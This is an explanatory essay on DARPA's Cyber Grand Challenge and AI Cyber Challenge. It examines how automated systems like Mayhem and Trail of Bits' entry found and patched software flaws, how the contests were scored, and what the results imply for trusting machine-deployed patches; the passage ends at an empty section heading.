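# The Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge as evidence on autonomous cyber defense

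## What the two contests asked machines to do

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) were two public competitions for cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find, prove and repair security flaws in other software. People designed and built the systems but could not help them while they competed. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, ran both competitions. CGC ended in August 2016 with a one-day final in Las Vegas, which the system Mayhem won. AIxCC ended in August 2025, when DARPA named Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, the winner.

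DARPA ran the contests because people are slow to repair software. DARPA (2016) cited an estimate that a software flaw lasts ten months on average before someone finds and patches it, and gave the example of Heartbleed, a bug that remained in many of the world's computer systems for nearly two and a half years. A machine that found and patched flaws in minutes would leave attackers much less time to exploit them. Large language models arrived between the two contests, which allow an unusual before-and-after comparison because DARPA set much the same task nine years apart, with seven finalists each time.

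### One flaw and three patches

A small program might store a user's nickname by setting aside 64 bytes of memory and copying in whatever the user sends, without checking the length. If a user sends 100 bytes, the last 36 overwrite whatever the program keeps next to that space. The program may crash or continue with corrupted data. If the sender chose those 36 bytes carefully, the program may run the sender's instructions.

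The missing length check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. The 100-byte nickname is a proof of vulnerability, an input that shows the flaw is real by triggering it. A patch is a change to the program meant to remove the vulnerability. Here are three possible patches.

- **A good fix.** The program compares the length with 64 before it copies, and answers anything longer with an error message. Every nickname that used to fit still works, and no nickname of any length can reach the neighboring memory.
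- **A fix that breaks a feature.** The program makes the same comparison, but with a limit of 32. The overflow is gone. So is the service for every user whose nickname runs from 33 to 64 bytes.
- **A fix that only hides the crash.** The program sets aside 128 bytes instead of 64 and still checks nothing. The 100-byte nickname now fits, so the proof no longer does anything. An attacker who sends 200 bytes gets the old result.

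The obvious way to check a patch is to run the proof again, but all three patches pass. To catch the limit of 32, a tester has to try a nickname longer than that. The enlarged space can be caught with a longer proof or by a reader who understands the code. Much of the difficulty in judging automated repair already appears in this toy case.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required a patch to remove the vulnerability while preserving the software's intended function. Unrealistic patches that merely hide an issue were grounds for disqualification. The guide's example is a double free, an error in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would remove the error, but the program would then never release any memory.

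### How a machine finds a flaw and checks a repair

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. A fuzzer would find the nickname overflow almost at once, since any long input triggers it. It does much worse when the flaw can be triggered only under a condition that random inputs rarely meet, for instance if the program copies the nickname only after the user enters the right eight-digit code.

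Symbolic execution suits that second case better. It works out mathematically which inputs drive a program down a chosen path. The tool treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions along the path (the code matches, the length exceeds 64) and uses a solver to find values that meet all of them. Paths multiply with every branch and loop, so a large program can have more than the method can handle. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) listed both techniques among the half-automated tools that contestants were to combine into one unmanned system.

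Neither technique helps much if the failure leaves no trace. A 65-byte nickname might overwrite a single unused byte, and the program would keep running normally. A sanitizer is a tool built into a test version of a program to report errors, such as memory misuse, when they occur. Each sanitizer detects its own class of error, so the wrong choice can miss a real flaw. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the main study of AIxCC, describes a planted arithmetic overflow in the video decoder dav1d that the usual memory sanitizer could not detect. Several teams had included the right sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.

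Functionality tests check that a patched program still does what the original did. In 2016 these were "service polls", requests that the organizers' equipment sent over the network to each running program. A program could fail a poll just by answering too slowly. In 2025 the organizers used each project's own public tests and added some of their own, and contestants did not always have a way to run them before submitting. Such tests cover only the behavior that someone thought to test, so a patch that limits nicknames to 32 bytes will pass if no test tries a 50-byte nickname.

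The main technical addition in 2025 was the language-model agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools, so that it can read source code, run a program, look at the result and try again. An agent can read the condition an input must meet to reach a flaw and write one that meets it, whereas a fuzzer has to find one by chance. To see how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the winning system, ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted for the 2025 final. It found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to need more structure. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that this fuzzing had missed, including some that required compressed or URL-encoded input or a complicated file format.

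The study gives most of the credit to language models. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison, because some of the systems also had better fuzzers. The change is clearer in repair, where all seven finalists used language models to write source code patches like those a programmer would write.

### The formats

CGC was modeled on capture the flag, a game in which security experts defend their own services while attacking those of their rivals. More than 100 teams started, according to DARPA's program summary, *CGC*. LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reports that 28 of them took part in the 24-hour qualifying round, which used 131 programs. The organizers wrote these programs for the contest and supplied them as compiled code, the form a processor runs, which is much harder to read than source code. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating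 system that DARPA built as a layer over an existing open-source one. DARPA's accounts of how long the final lasted range from eight hours to nearly twelve. Based on the start and end times in the event's archived record, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, it lasted about 9 hours and 13 minutes, divided into 96 rounds.

AIxCC replaced the Cyber Grand Challenge's purpose-built programs with open-source software that people use, including the download tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. The scored part of the final comprised 48 challenges from 24 projects, each with between 16,000 and 4.9 million lines of code. Systems had to search a whole project in some challenges and examine one proposed change, as a reviewer would, in others. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, stresses that each system worked on the organizers' material independently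 and never attacked or analyzed a rival's software.

The second contest also had more money. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) budgeted $29.5 million for it: up to $7 million for small businesses at the start, $2 million for each of seven semifinal winners, and $8.5 million for the final.

| | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Qualifier June 2015; final August 4, 2016 | Semifinal August 2024; final round from June 26, 2025; results August 8, 2025 |
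| Teams | Over 100 at the start, 7 finalists | 42 entrants, 7 finalists |
| Length of final | About 9 hours | About 143 hours |
| Prizes in the final | $2 million, $1 million, $750,000 | $4 million, $3 million, $1.5 million |
| Software | Compiled toy programs on DECREE | Real open-source projects, C and Java source code |
| Task | Attack and defense | Defense only |
| Human help during the final | Banned | Banned |
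| Destination of patches | Running services | A grader |

DARPA set strict limits on human help in both the 2015 qualifier and the final. For the qualifier, DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) allowed a team to reboot a crashed server or correct a bug in its own system, as long as nobody had learned anything from the challenge programs. Anyone who had looked inside those programs could no longer touch the system. For the final, DARPA considered scheduled breaks for debugging but decided against them. According to its *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016), the agency would end remote access at 3 p.m. the day before, remove the cables and certify that nothing connected the machines to the outside. Teams did not have to attend the final.

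In 2025 the systems ran in the cloud, and DARPA revoked each team's access to its cloud account when the round opened. The systems could still reach approved commercial language models and the resources they needed to build the software. In *AIxCC recap*, lkmidas (2025), a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, describes a round as an exchange between only the organizers' interface and the team's system. Runner-up Trail of Bits (2025) wrote that the organizers "strictly prohibited" human interaction.

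There is little reason to doubt that the machines ran on their own, but they followed rules that people had written in advance, such as which checks a patch must pass and how long to wait before sending it.

### Where the patches went

The most important difference for trust is what happened to a finished patch. In 2016 the machine that produced the patch also put it into service. Each finalist machine administered its own networked host, and DARPA made it responsible for deploying the contest software there and keeping it running. It could also install filters on the network traffic reaching the host.

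The FAQ set the timetable for patches. If a machine submitted a patch in round 10, the service went down for round 11 and scored nothing, while DARPA inspected the patch and rival machines could obtain a copy to study. In round 12 the patched program went live and faced both the service polls and the rivals' attacks. Rounds lasted at least four minutes, and no step in the schedule required a person to approve the patch. The machines also had no scoring tool on which to test a patch first, so they accepted the certain loss of one round for an uncertain gain in security, and a bad patch harmed a running service. Mike Walker, who managed the program, said afterwards that he was amazed at how fast the machines had "fielded patches in response" to attacks on software they had never seen.

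In 2025, each system sent the organizers its patch as a text file listing the lines to change. Under DARPA's procedure, the grading software applied the change to a copy of the code, built the program and ran the functionality tests. After the deadline, it tested the patch against proofs of vulnerability from all the teams and the organizers. This guards against enlarged-space repairs much better than testing against a single proof. Reviewers then assessed the patches' quality. No service ran the patched program and no user depended on it, so a wrong patch lost the team points but did no other harm. As DARPA (2025) explained when it released the scoring guide, the planted flaws existed only in the contest's copies of the software. When the systems found real flaws, the organizers informed the projects' maintainers.

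Autonomous remediation, in the strict sense, means that a machine writes a patch and deploys it without human approval. Only CGC tested this, using toy programs on a sealed network. AIxCC tested writing patches for software of realistic size, but not deploying them. The contests show progress in technical skill, but AIxCC's 2025 systems had less authority over their patches than CGC's 2016 systems did. Neither contest tested a machine that repairs real software and then runs the repaired version.

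The procedures for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) final contain no deployment step, though the language used to describe the contests can obscure this. In March 2025, for example, AIxCC program manager Andrew Carney said the semifinal had shown that AI systems can "develop and deploy patches" in minutes.

Using the contests as evidence raises three questions. How much did the machines decide for themselves, and how much had their builders decided beforehand? How often did the machines' patches break the software or fail to fix the flaw, including in cases the tests missed? Given those answers, when would it be reasonable to let a machine repair, without human review, a system that people rely on?

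## The 2015 qualifying round: patches that fixed the flaw and damaged the program

CGC's 24-hour qualifying round on June 3, 2015, produced the first figures from either contest on how often machine-written patches broke software. For each of the 131 programs, a system could return a repaired version and an input that crashed the original. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event* reports that human experts in such contests usually face about ten programs over 48 hours. It also reports that the competing teams together fixed all 590 flaws known to the organizers.

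That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it pools 28 systems, counting a flaw as fixed if any one of them removed it, and doesn't measure whether the repaired programs still worked. The best single case for examining whether they did is the entry from Trail of Bits, the security company that came second in AIxCC ten years later. *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) is the company's unusually frank account of its system, which repaired 94 of the 131 programs but failed to reach the final.

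### How DARPA scored a patch

For each program, a team's score was the product of three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

DARPA added these scores up over all the programs, except for five that it had chosen in advance as purely diagnostic.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores, one for functionality and one for performance. For functionality, DARPA sent each repaired program at least 1,000 test requests and counted the share it answered correctly. The people who wrote the programs also wrote the software that generated these requests and judged the answers. For performance, DARPA took the largest of three overheads: extra processor time, extra memory, and a quarter of the extra file size. An overhead of up to 10% carried no penalty, and one of 100% or more reduced availability to zero. Between those points, the score fell faster than a straight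 line would. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, the functionality score did too, so a program that lost half its functions lost more than half its score.

Shortly before the event, a contestant complained that the limits on memory and file size were too severe for such small programs. DARPA replied that it measured overhead against a version that a human expert had repaired, so each program was known to have an efficient repair.

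The security score depended on proofs of vulnerability from two sources, the program's author and the rival teams. If a patch blocked none of the author's proofs, security was zero. Otherwise it was

security = 1 + (reference + consensus) / 2

where "reference" is the share of the author's proofs that the patch blocked. "Consensus" is 1 if the patch also blocked every proof from the other teams, and 0 if any of them got through. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, an article by designers of the scoring, explain why the author's proofs carried more weight. A dishonest team could have registered several fake teams and had them submit proofs that only it knew how to block.

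Evaluation was 2 if the team's own proof crashed the original program and 1 if it did not. A perfect patch with a working proof therefore earned 4 points, and a perfect patch alone earned 2. A proof without a patch earned nothing, and neither did returning the program unchanged. (DARPA altered several of these terms for the final.)

Partial fixes scored well under this formula. If the author supplied four proofs, the patch blocked one of them, and a rival's proof also got through, the security score would still be 1.125, more than half of the maximum. A program could therefore count among the 94 repaired with some of its known flaws still in place. There were 590 known flaws in all, or four to five per program.

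### Checks everywhere, or only near a known flaw

The Trail of Bits system looked for flaws with a fuzzer and two symbolic execution engines. The three tools shared a pool of inputs, which the system kept as small as it could while covering as many branches of the code as possible. Typically, the fuzzer altered recorded network traffic, a symbolic engine altered the result, and the fuzzer altered it again until the program crashed. The system found flaws in 65 programs, and Trail of Bits ranked second among the top ten teams by the number of verified flaws.

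Patching was harder because the contestants had only compiled code. The system used the tool McSema to translate each program into LLVM bitcode, an intermediate form used by compilers that is far easier to analyze and change. It inserted checks on the program's memory accesses, then converted the result back into an executable. If a check failed, the program shut down in an orderly way.

In the nickname program from the previous section, a patch of this kind would let the program start copying the 100-byte nickname and make it exit when a check caught a write beyond the 64 bytes, instead of adding the missing length check. Under the qualifier's rules this was as good as a real repair, because a proof had to cause a particular kind of crash, such as a memory fault, and an orderly exit did not qualify. Only the sender of the long nickname lost service, because DECREE, the contest's operating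 system, started a new copy of the program for every connection. On a server where one process handles many users, the same patch could let an attacker disconnect all of them at will.

Trail of Bits developed two strategies for placing the checks. Bug-based patching started from the memory access where the system had found a flaw and added checks to nearby accesses that might be unsafe. Generic patching added checks to every access except those the system could prove safe. The team tried both but used only generic patching in the contest. Bug-based patching produced slightly faster programs, but generic patching also fixed flaws that the system had never found.

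The system found flaws in 65 programs but repaired 94, so it repaired at least 29 without having found a flaw in them. Bug-based patching could not have repaired those programs because it needs a known flaw, and an unrepaired program scored zero.

Other teams probably did something similar. LegitBS reports that the teams found flaws in "more than 99" of the 131 programs, yet together fixed every known flaw. So in as many as 31 programs, some system removed a flaw that no system had found. Price and colleagues write that the organizers penalized memory and processor use partly to steer teams toward correcting the particular flaw instead of hardening the whole program. But a team that could not find the flaw had a strong reason to harden the whole program anyway, because an unpatched program scored zero.

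### What the patches did to the programs

Of the 94 programs that the Trail of Bits system repaired, 56 kept all their functions, 30 kept some, and 8 did not work, so about two in five repairs damaged the program.

Trail of Bits suspected that McSema had made translation errors, though it had not yet been able to confirm this. If so, the damage came mostly from the translation rather than from the flaws or the memory checks. The system had to translate the whole program to insert the checks, so an error could break a feature far from the flaw. A programmer with the source code could have changed a line or two and left everything else alone.

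The contestants' systems also had little to test their patches against, because DARPA did not release the functionality tests. Some programs came with a sample of recorded network traffic, from which a system could try to work out what the program was for, but DARPA told teams to expect gaps in the samples. If a patch broke a feature missing from the sample, a system testing against that sample would not have detected the damage.

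Trail of Bits ranked fifth among the top ten teams by the number of repaired programs that kept all their functions, so at least three of the seven finalists returned 56 such programs or fewer. This suggests that the Trail of Bits patches were not unusually destructive for 2015. But the ranking depends on how many programs a team repaired as well as how carefully it repaired them, so it does not give other teams' rates of damage, and the two-in-five figure should not be applied to the whole field.

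Most of the points the team lost must have been lost to programs that worked but ran slowly, so broken functions don't explain its ninth-place finish either. Every repaired program had a security score above 1, so the 56 intact programs alone would have earned more than 50 points at full speed, even if they included all five diagnostic programs. The entry's official total was 21.36. By the same arithmetic, average availability across the repaired programs was below a quarter.

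### A score the system got wrong

Trail of Bits did not expect this. Its system used the team's performance measurements to calculate its expected score, which would have earned second place. The middle column below shows the overheads for the worst patching method the team had measured.

| | Trail of Bits' own measurement | Official measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Median extra processor time | 33% | 76% |
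| Median extra memory | 69% | 28% |
| Total score | 106 | 21.36 |
| Place | 2nd | 9th |

The team's measurements showed that the patches usually added negligible processor time but far too much memory use. The engineers therefore reworked the patches to use less memory and more processor time. That may account for some of the difference in the memory figures, but the team's processor figure was wrong. DARPA scored each program on its worst overhead. If availability had fallen in a straight line from 1 at 10% overhead to 0 at 100%, an overhead of 76% would have left 0.27, but the real curve was steeper. The rework thus increased the overhead that was already losing the team most of its points, and the entry came last among the top ten for performance.

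DARPA's secrecy was partly to blame. The agency published its formula but withheld the measuring code because, it explained in its FAQ, nobody had a technology that could guarantee the code's integrity once competitors could study it. Price and colleagues later conceded that this attempt to prevent gaming had left "too much ambiguity" and led some teams to model performance incorrectly. They thought they should have said clearly that they would count only the processor cycles a program spent in its own code, not the time the operating system spent on its behalf. DARPA did explain this in the FAQ, but only on May 22, twelve days before the event.

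Secrecy only partly explains Trail of Bits' error, because an error that large was avoidable. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* showed teams how to estimate their own overheads, though it warned that the official measurements were more precise. In 100 test runs on programs from an earlier practice event, DARPA found that its public timing tool differed from the official equipment by an average of 0.5%. The gap grew for programs that called on the operating system very often, but DARPA expected close agreement for most programs.

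DARPA's two practice events, in December 2014 and April 2015, could also have exposed the slowdown, because DARPA scored the teams' submissions with the official equipment. But the patching part of the Trail of Bits system was not fully working until after the second event. Trail of Bits wrote that the slowdown was not a fundamental problem and that the company would have fixed it had it known. That is plausible, and it makes the case more worrying, since a fixable fault survived only because the team trusted its own performance measurements, which it had no second source to check. The team had guarded against other risks by running three copies of the system in different regions, in case Amazon's cloud failed in one of them, and by using 297 servers where 17 would have been enough.

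The same patches might have slowed a large real-world service by a much smaller percentage, because the contest programs were tiny. Price and colleagues acknowledge that in some of them, a single extra page of memory, the small fixed block in which an operating system allocates memory, could reduce availability to zero. Very short running times caused the same problem for processor use. The programs' size does not excuse the error in the system's estimate of its own score, because that estimate was for the same kind of tiny programs.

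More computing power or more careful tuning would not have helped either. The team chose its patching methods by testing the patches for speed and security, so better optimization would only have fitted them more closely to the wrong measurement. Because of this error, Trail of Bits missed the final and the $750,000 that each finalist received to prepare. A machine authorized to deploy its patches would have approved them based on the same estimate. Before a machine is given that authority, someone who depends on the service should measure the patched program independently. DARPA did so here only after the patches were submitted.

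## Mayhem, the 2016 winner

In the 2016 final, unlike in the qualifier, a system could earn points for a flawed program without patching it. DARPA also sent each system measurements of how its installed patches ran, which Trail of Bits had lacked during the qualifier, so systems could take those measurements into account when deciding whether to patch. Mayhem, the winner, patched very little. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the third-placed team's account of the final, reports that Mayhem patched only 10 programs in a contest with 82 services.

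Mayhem belonged to ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. The fullest description of it comes from the company's chief executive, Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. The university team had run an earlier research version on 37,391 programs from the Linux distribution Debian. It found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that would give an attacker a command line on the machine. Mayhem's ability to repair programs was newer. Brumley explains how it made and chose its patches but doesn't report how many of them broke a program, so there is no figure to compare with the two in five for Trail of Bits.

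### From program to flaw

Mayhem first translated each compiled program into an intermediate form that is easier to analyze, then ran fuzzing and symbolic execution on it together. The researchers had originally favored symbolic execution, but Brumley writes that they learned from the contest to combine several techniques instead of looking for the best one.

For instance, if the nickname program requires an eight-digit code, symbolic execution can solve for the code and pass the fuzzer an input that contains it. The fuzzer then quickly varies the rest of the input and soon crashes the program with a long nickname.

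In this example, the fuzzer gets credit for the discovery. Mayhem's statistics likewise credit only the tool that made the final step, which was fuzzing for 67% of its bugs and symbolic execution for 33%. According to Brumley, the fuzzer often succeeded because symbolic execution had already reached a promising part of the code. Fuzzing alone would presumably have found fewer than 67% of the bugs. Mayhem also searched the area around each crash, on the theory that another bug was probably nearby.

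Price and colleagues describe two kinds of proof that earned credit in the final, where a crash alone earned none. The first stood in for taking control of a program. It had to crash the program with pre-agreed values in two of the processor's registers, including the one that holds the address of the next instruction. The second stood in for stealing a secret and had to read four bytes from a protected page of memory.

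### From flaw to patch

As soon as a program arrived, Mayhem began generating regression tests, which record how the original program responds to inputs so that later versions can be compared with it. In ForAllSecure's interview *The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge With David Brumley* (2019), Brumley explained that fuzzing and symbolic execution produce these tests as a by-product of searching for bugs. Mayhem ran the tests on each patched version to check whether its responses had changed or it had become slower.

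This was a sensible approach, since DARPA kept its functionality tests secret. A fuzzer tries nicknames of many lengths, so a patch that wrongly limited them to 32 bytes would probably fail at once. But the tests covered only behavior that the tools had reached. They also used the original program as the standard of correctness, although it was known to be flawed. They could detect that a patch had changed the program's behavior, but other evidence, such as whether the input was part of an attack, was needed to tell whether the patch had fixed a flaw or broken a legitimate function.

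Mayhem made two kinds of patch. The first, hardening, added general protections to the whole program, whether or not Mayhem had found a flaw in it. One such protection, the stack canary, is a value that the program places next to a piece of memory and checks later. If an overflow has changed the value, the program stops before using the corrupted data. Another, control flow integrity, checks that the program jumps only to places its code is supposed to reach. The second kind of patch added safety checks at the location of a particular bug that Mayhem had found.

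Each program could therefore have several candidate patches, which differed in speed and memory use. Mayhem measured them all, along with the unmodified program, against its regression tests and picked the best. Brumley's rule was that if a patch had more than 5% overhead, it might be better to run the original, bugs included, unless someone was likely to attack it.

### When a patch was worth installing

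The 5% came from DARPA's scoring. For each service in each round, a system earned

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability still ran from 0 to 1, but the overhead allowed without penalty fell from 10% to 5%, which Price and colleagues considered closer to what industry demands of security products. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system exploited on that service. DARPA no longer tested the patches against proofs from the programs' authors, so a flaw that no rival exploited did not lower the score.

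Installing a patch set a service's availability to zero for one round. A simplified score shows how this affected the decision to patch. It omits the factor of 100, holds evaluation at 1 and assumes that the patch blocks every attack. An unpatched service earns 1 point per round under attack and 2 points otherwise. A patched service earns 0 in the first round and 2a in each later one, where a is its availability. The running totals are as follows.

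| Rounds, including installation | Left alone, attacked every round | Patched, a = 1 | Patched, a = 0.7 | Left alone, never attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 5.6 | 10 |

After n rounds under constant attack, the unpatched service has n points and the patched one has 2a(n − 1). These are equal when

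n = 2a / (2a − 1)

A perfect patch breaks even after 2 rounds, and a patch with availability of 0.7 breaks even after 3.5. If availability is 0.5 or lower, the patch never breaks even, even though it stops every attack. If nobody attacks, a patch with availability a loses 2 points in the first round and 2(1 − a) in every round after that.

Most services fell between constant attack and none. If rivals would exploit the unpatched service in k of the n rounds, the patch pays off only when

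k > 2a + 2n(1 − a)

A perfect patch is worth deploying only if it prevents more than two rounds of successful attack, however long the service stays in play. An imperfect patch loses some points every round, so it has to prevent more rounds of successful attack the longer the service stays in play. Services in the final stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average. Over that time, a patch with availability of 0.9 would have had to prevent more than five rounds of successful attack to be worth deploying.

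Patching lost even more points for a system that was attacking well. Team Shellphish notes that DARPA scheduled no attacks by or against a team on a service while that team's patch was going in. A system that was exploiting all six rivals on a service, with none exploiting it, lost 4 points for the round instead of 2.

So a system needed to predict attacks, and most services never suffered one. Price and colleagues report that competitors proved only 20 of the 82 services vulnerable, and conclude that patching only in response to an attack would have scored better than patching in advance. Alex Rebert, who led the ForAllSecure team, explained how Mayhem estimated the danger in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, an episode of the company's podcast. Rivals would probably also find any bug that Mayhem found within seconds of starting on a program. DARPA also told each team when its own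 services crashed, which might mean that a rival had found a bug. Rivals might draw the same conclusion from a crash, so when Mayhem had one that it could not turn into a working exploit, it sent the crash anyway to try to make them waste a round on patching.

The policy seems to have done Mayhem little harm. By Team Shellphish's count, rivals exploited Mayhem on 7 services in the first 49 rounds, the same number as on Shellphish's own system, which patched nearly everything. But they exploited Mayhem for longer, in 54 service-rounds against 29 (one service-round is one service in one round). At full availability, Mayhem would have lost about 2,500 points from the extra 25, roughly as many as from 12 or 13 rounds of downtime on services that nobody was attacking.

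Brumley said of the final that "humans made zero decisions", which is true of the day itself. Mayhem's builders had chosen the signals it monitored and devised the 5% rule, but Mayhem had to apply them to programs that none of the builders had seen.

### The stall

Partway through the final, Mayhem stopped submitting anything. The team noticed because Mayhem was supposed to send attacks every round, real or fake, and the traffic records that DARPA shared showed none. The engineers could see only the machine's temperature and power use, and it was still drawing plenty of power. They asked DARPA to let them reboot it.

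DARPA paused the game and found no fault in its own equipment, so it refused. Mike Walker, the program manager, said, "Mayhem had simply stopped playing the game, and we had to allow it".

The cause remains uncertain, partly because the team had not set Mayhem to keep detailed logs. The engineers told Vamosi that data seemed to arrive faster than Mayhem could process it. The backlog grew until Mayhem was sending submissions for rounds that had already ended, which DARPA's system rejected. A failing disk in the main database machine may have started the problem. One engineer also said they had never run the system for so long. DARPA's practice sessions would not have helped much, since Team Shellphish recalls that they usually lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds.

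Accounts differ on when Mayhem failed. An analyst writing as fuzyll (2016) says that it did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reports that it crashed more than halfway through, and Team Shellphish says it was offline for most of the second half. The earlier time looks more likely, because Shellphish's data show that Mayhem made 185 of its 187 successful attacks in the first 49 rounds. The last two might have come during a brief recovery that the engineers remember near the end, when a service stayed in play long enough for a very late submission to count.

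The team assumed it had lost, but Mayhem's services kept running while the system was inactive, and unpatched services had no overhead or downtime. Because few attacks succeeded in the second half, each service earned close to 2 points per round. A broadcast commentator put Mayhem's lead at 10,000 points in round 60. It finished 8,006 points ahead of the runner-up, Xandra, so its lead shrank by only around 2,000 points over about 35 rounds of near-total inactivity.

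### What a system that did nothing would have scored

Using DARPA's published data, fuzyll estimated what an idle system would have scored. The estimate assigned 200 points for each service in each round, or 100 if any competitor had exploited that service on any rival in that round.

| System | Points |
|---|---|
| Mayhem (1st) | 270,042 |
| Xandra (2nd) | 262,036 |
| *Idle system, fuzyll's estimate* | *258,500* |
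| *Idle system, Team Shellphish's estimate* | *255,678* |
| Mechanical Phish (3rd) | 254,452 |

On these figures, an entrant that connected and then did nothing would have finished behind only two of the seven finalists, taking third place and $750,000.

The round-by-round scores show that Mayhem built its whole advantage over the idle system in about two hours. It gained 11,793 points on that system between rounds 7 and 29, slightly more than its final margin of 11,542. It never outscored the idle system in any round from 38 onward, and the two scores were identical from round 71 to round 94. The totals do not show how much of the advantage came from attacks and how much from patches.

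fuzyll gives two caveats. The calculation trusts that DARPA scored every round correctly, which fuzyll had not been able to audit in full. It may also miss some attacks. If every rival had already patched a service, an exploit might have failed against all of them and so left no success in the data, yet it would have worked on a system that never patched.

Team Shellphish's estimate was less favorable to the idle system because it counted a service as exploited in every round after anyone first exploited it. The team had a similar concern about missing attacks, since teams might have held back exploits when all their rivals had patched, but thought this unlikely to matter much. Mayhem had patched only 10 programs, so there was nearly always at least one unpatched target.

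The exact ranking is still sensitive to small changes. In the Shellphish estimate, the idle system beats third place by 1,226 points, and 13 more exploited service-rounds out of 1,422 would reverse that. A real idle entrant would also have been an easy target, and neither estimate adds the points that its attackers would have gained. It might well have finished fourth or fifth, but it would hardly have finished far behind the field, so the final standings are a poor measure of how well the machines could repair software.

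fuzyll did not think DARPA had designed the contest badly, and attributed the idle system's high score to the difficulty of the task and the immaturity of the machines. Because only a rival's successful attack could lower a security score, the teams that gained consistently were those with both a working exploit and a working patch. This suited a contest meant to reward understanding a flaw over adding general protections. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* argues that the outcome was hard to foresee because it depended on the scores the teams happened to achieve.

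The designers were a little less satisfied. Price and colleagues write that attacks based on the known flaws might have given teams more reason to install defenses, and would have shown the patching ability already seen in the qualifier. The systems did have this ability, as Dark Reading reports that six of the seven patched a challenge's reproduction of the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a famous worm.

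The scoring did reflect a tradeoff that matters outside a contest, since a patch is certain to cause downtime but may not prevent an attack. By fuzyll's figures, rivals successfully attacked a service in 259 of the 1,422 service-rounds, or 18%. Perfect patches on all 82 services would have lost 16,400 points to downtime and gained 25,900 by blocking every one of those attacks. The net gain would have been at most 9,500 points, and an average loss of about 4% in availability would have wiped it out. Perfect patches on only the 20 vulnerable services would have brought a net gain of up to 21,900 points, so most of the value lay in knowing which services not to patch.

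### Against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to DARPA, it was the first machine invited to compete. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, according to the official results from the contest's organizer, LegitBS (2016). The winner, Carnegie Mellon's team PPP, had 113,555, and the team just above Mayhem had 73,368. LegitBS added that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

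The scores probably make the match look closer than it was. The organizers had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge format so that Mayhem could take part, and if they also kept its scoring, a team could again earn many points just by keeping its services running. However, the problems were much harder than those Mayhem was built for. In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, Tyler, a ForAllSecure engineer who also captained PPP, told Vamosi that DARPA's final had used around 100 programs of mostly easy or medium difficulty, whereas DEF CON used a dozen or fewer, all very hard.

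Mayhem had some real successes. PPP's players had found a bug that let them write a single zero byte outside its proper place in memory, but they thought it would be very tedious to exploit. Mayhem then used it to attack them. Its exploit altered a stored address with the zero byte, so that the program reloaded the wrong values into its variables, which opened a second way in. Human teams also copied Mayhem's patches. Tyler recalled that PPP sometimes installed one instead of writing its own, partly because the team knew that Mayhem did not hide back doors in them. He also recalled seeing other teams install Mayhem's patches. This is better evidence that the patches were good than anything in the final's scores, although Tyler had helped build Mayhem.

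Brumley, who ran ForAllSecure and mentored PPP, credited Mayhem with precision, brute force and scale, but wrote that it lacked people's abstraction, intuition and creativity. Abstraction meant setting details aside, and intuition meant sensing which part of the code deserved attention. Creativity meant inventing new kinds of attack, whereas Mayhem could look only for the kinds of flaw that people had programmed it to recognize. Brumley's example was the timing attack, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long a program takes to answer. Even a fast search for memory errors would not reveal one.

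Faulty traffic records also hurt Mayhem at DEF CON. DARPA's organizers had not wanted to expose their own contest software, so LegitBS built a separate version that was meant to behave the same way. Its records of network traffic swapped the sender and the receiver, so an attack by PPP on Mayhem appeared to come from Mayhem. The human players noticed this and corrected for it. Mayhem could not detect the error, just as it could not detect in the final that it was answering rounds that were already over. The DEF CON rules allowed people to help, so Rebert spent much of a night correcting the problem by hand, and Mayhem then found a few more crashes in the traffic.

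## Mechanical Phish and its rivals: patching against an opponent who reads the patch

Mechanical Phish, which came third in the 2016 final, patched 78 of the 82 services. Mayhem, the winner, patched 10, so the final gives much more evidence about Mechanical Phish's patches than about Mayhem's. About a dozen people from a research lab at the University of California, Santa Barbara, most of them graduate students, built Mechanical Phish in just over three months. They later released its code and described its mistakes in detail.

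### Three versions of each patch

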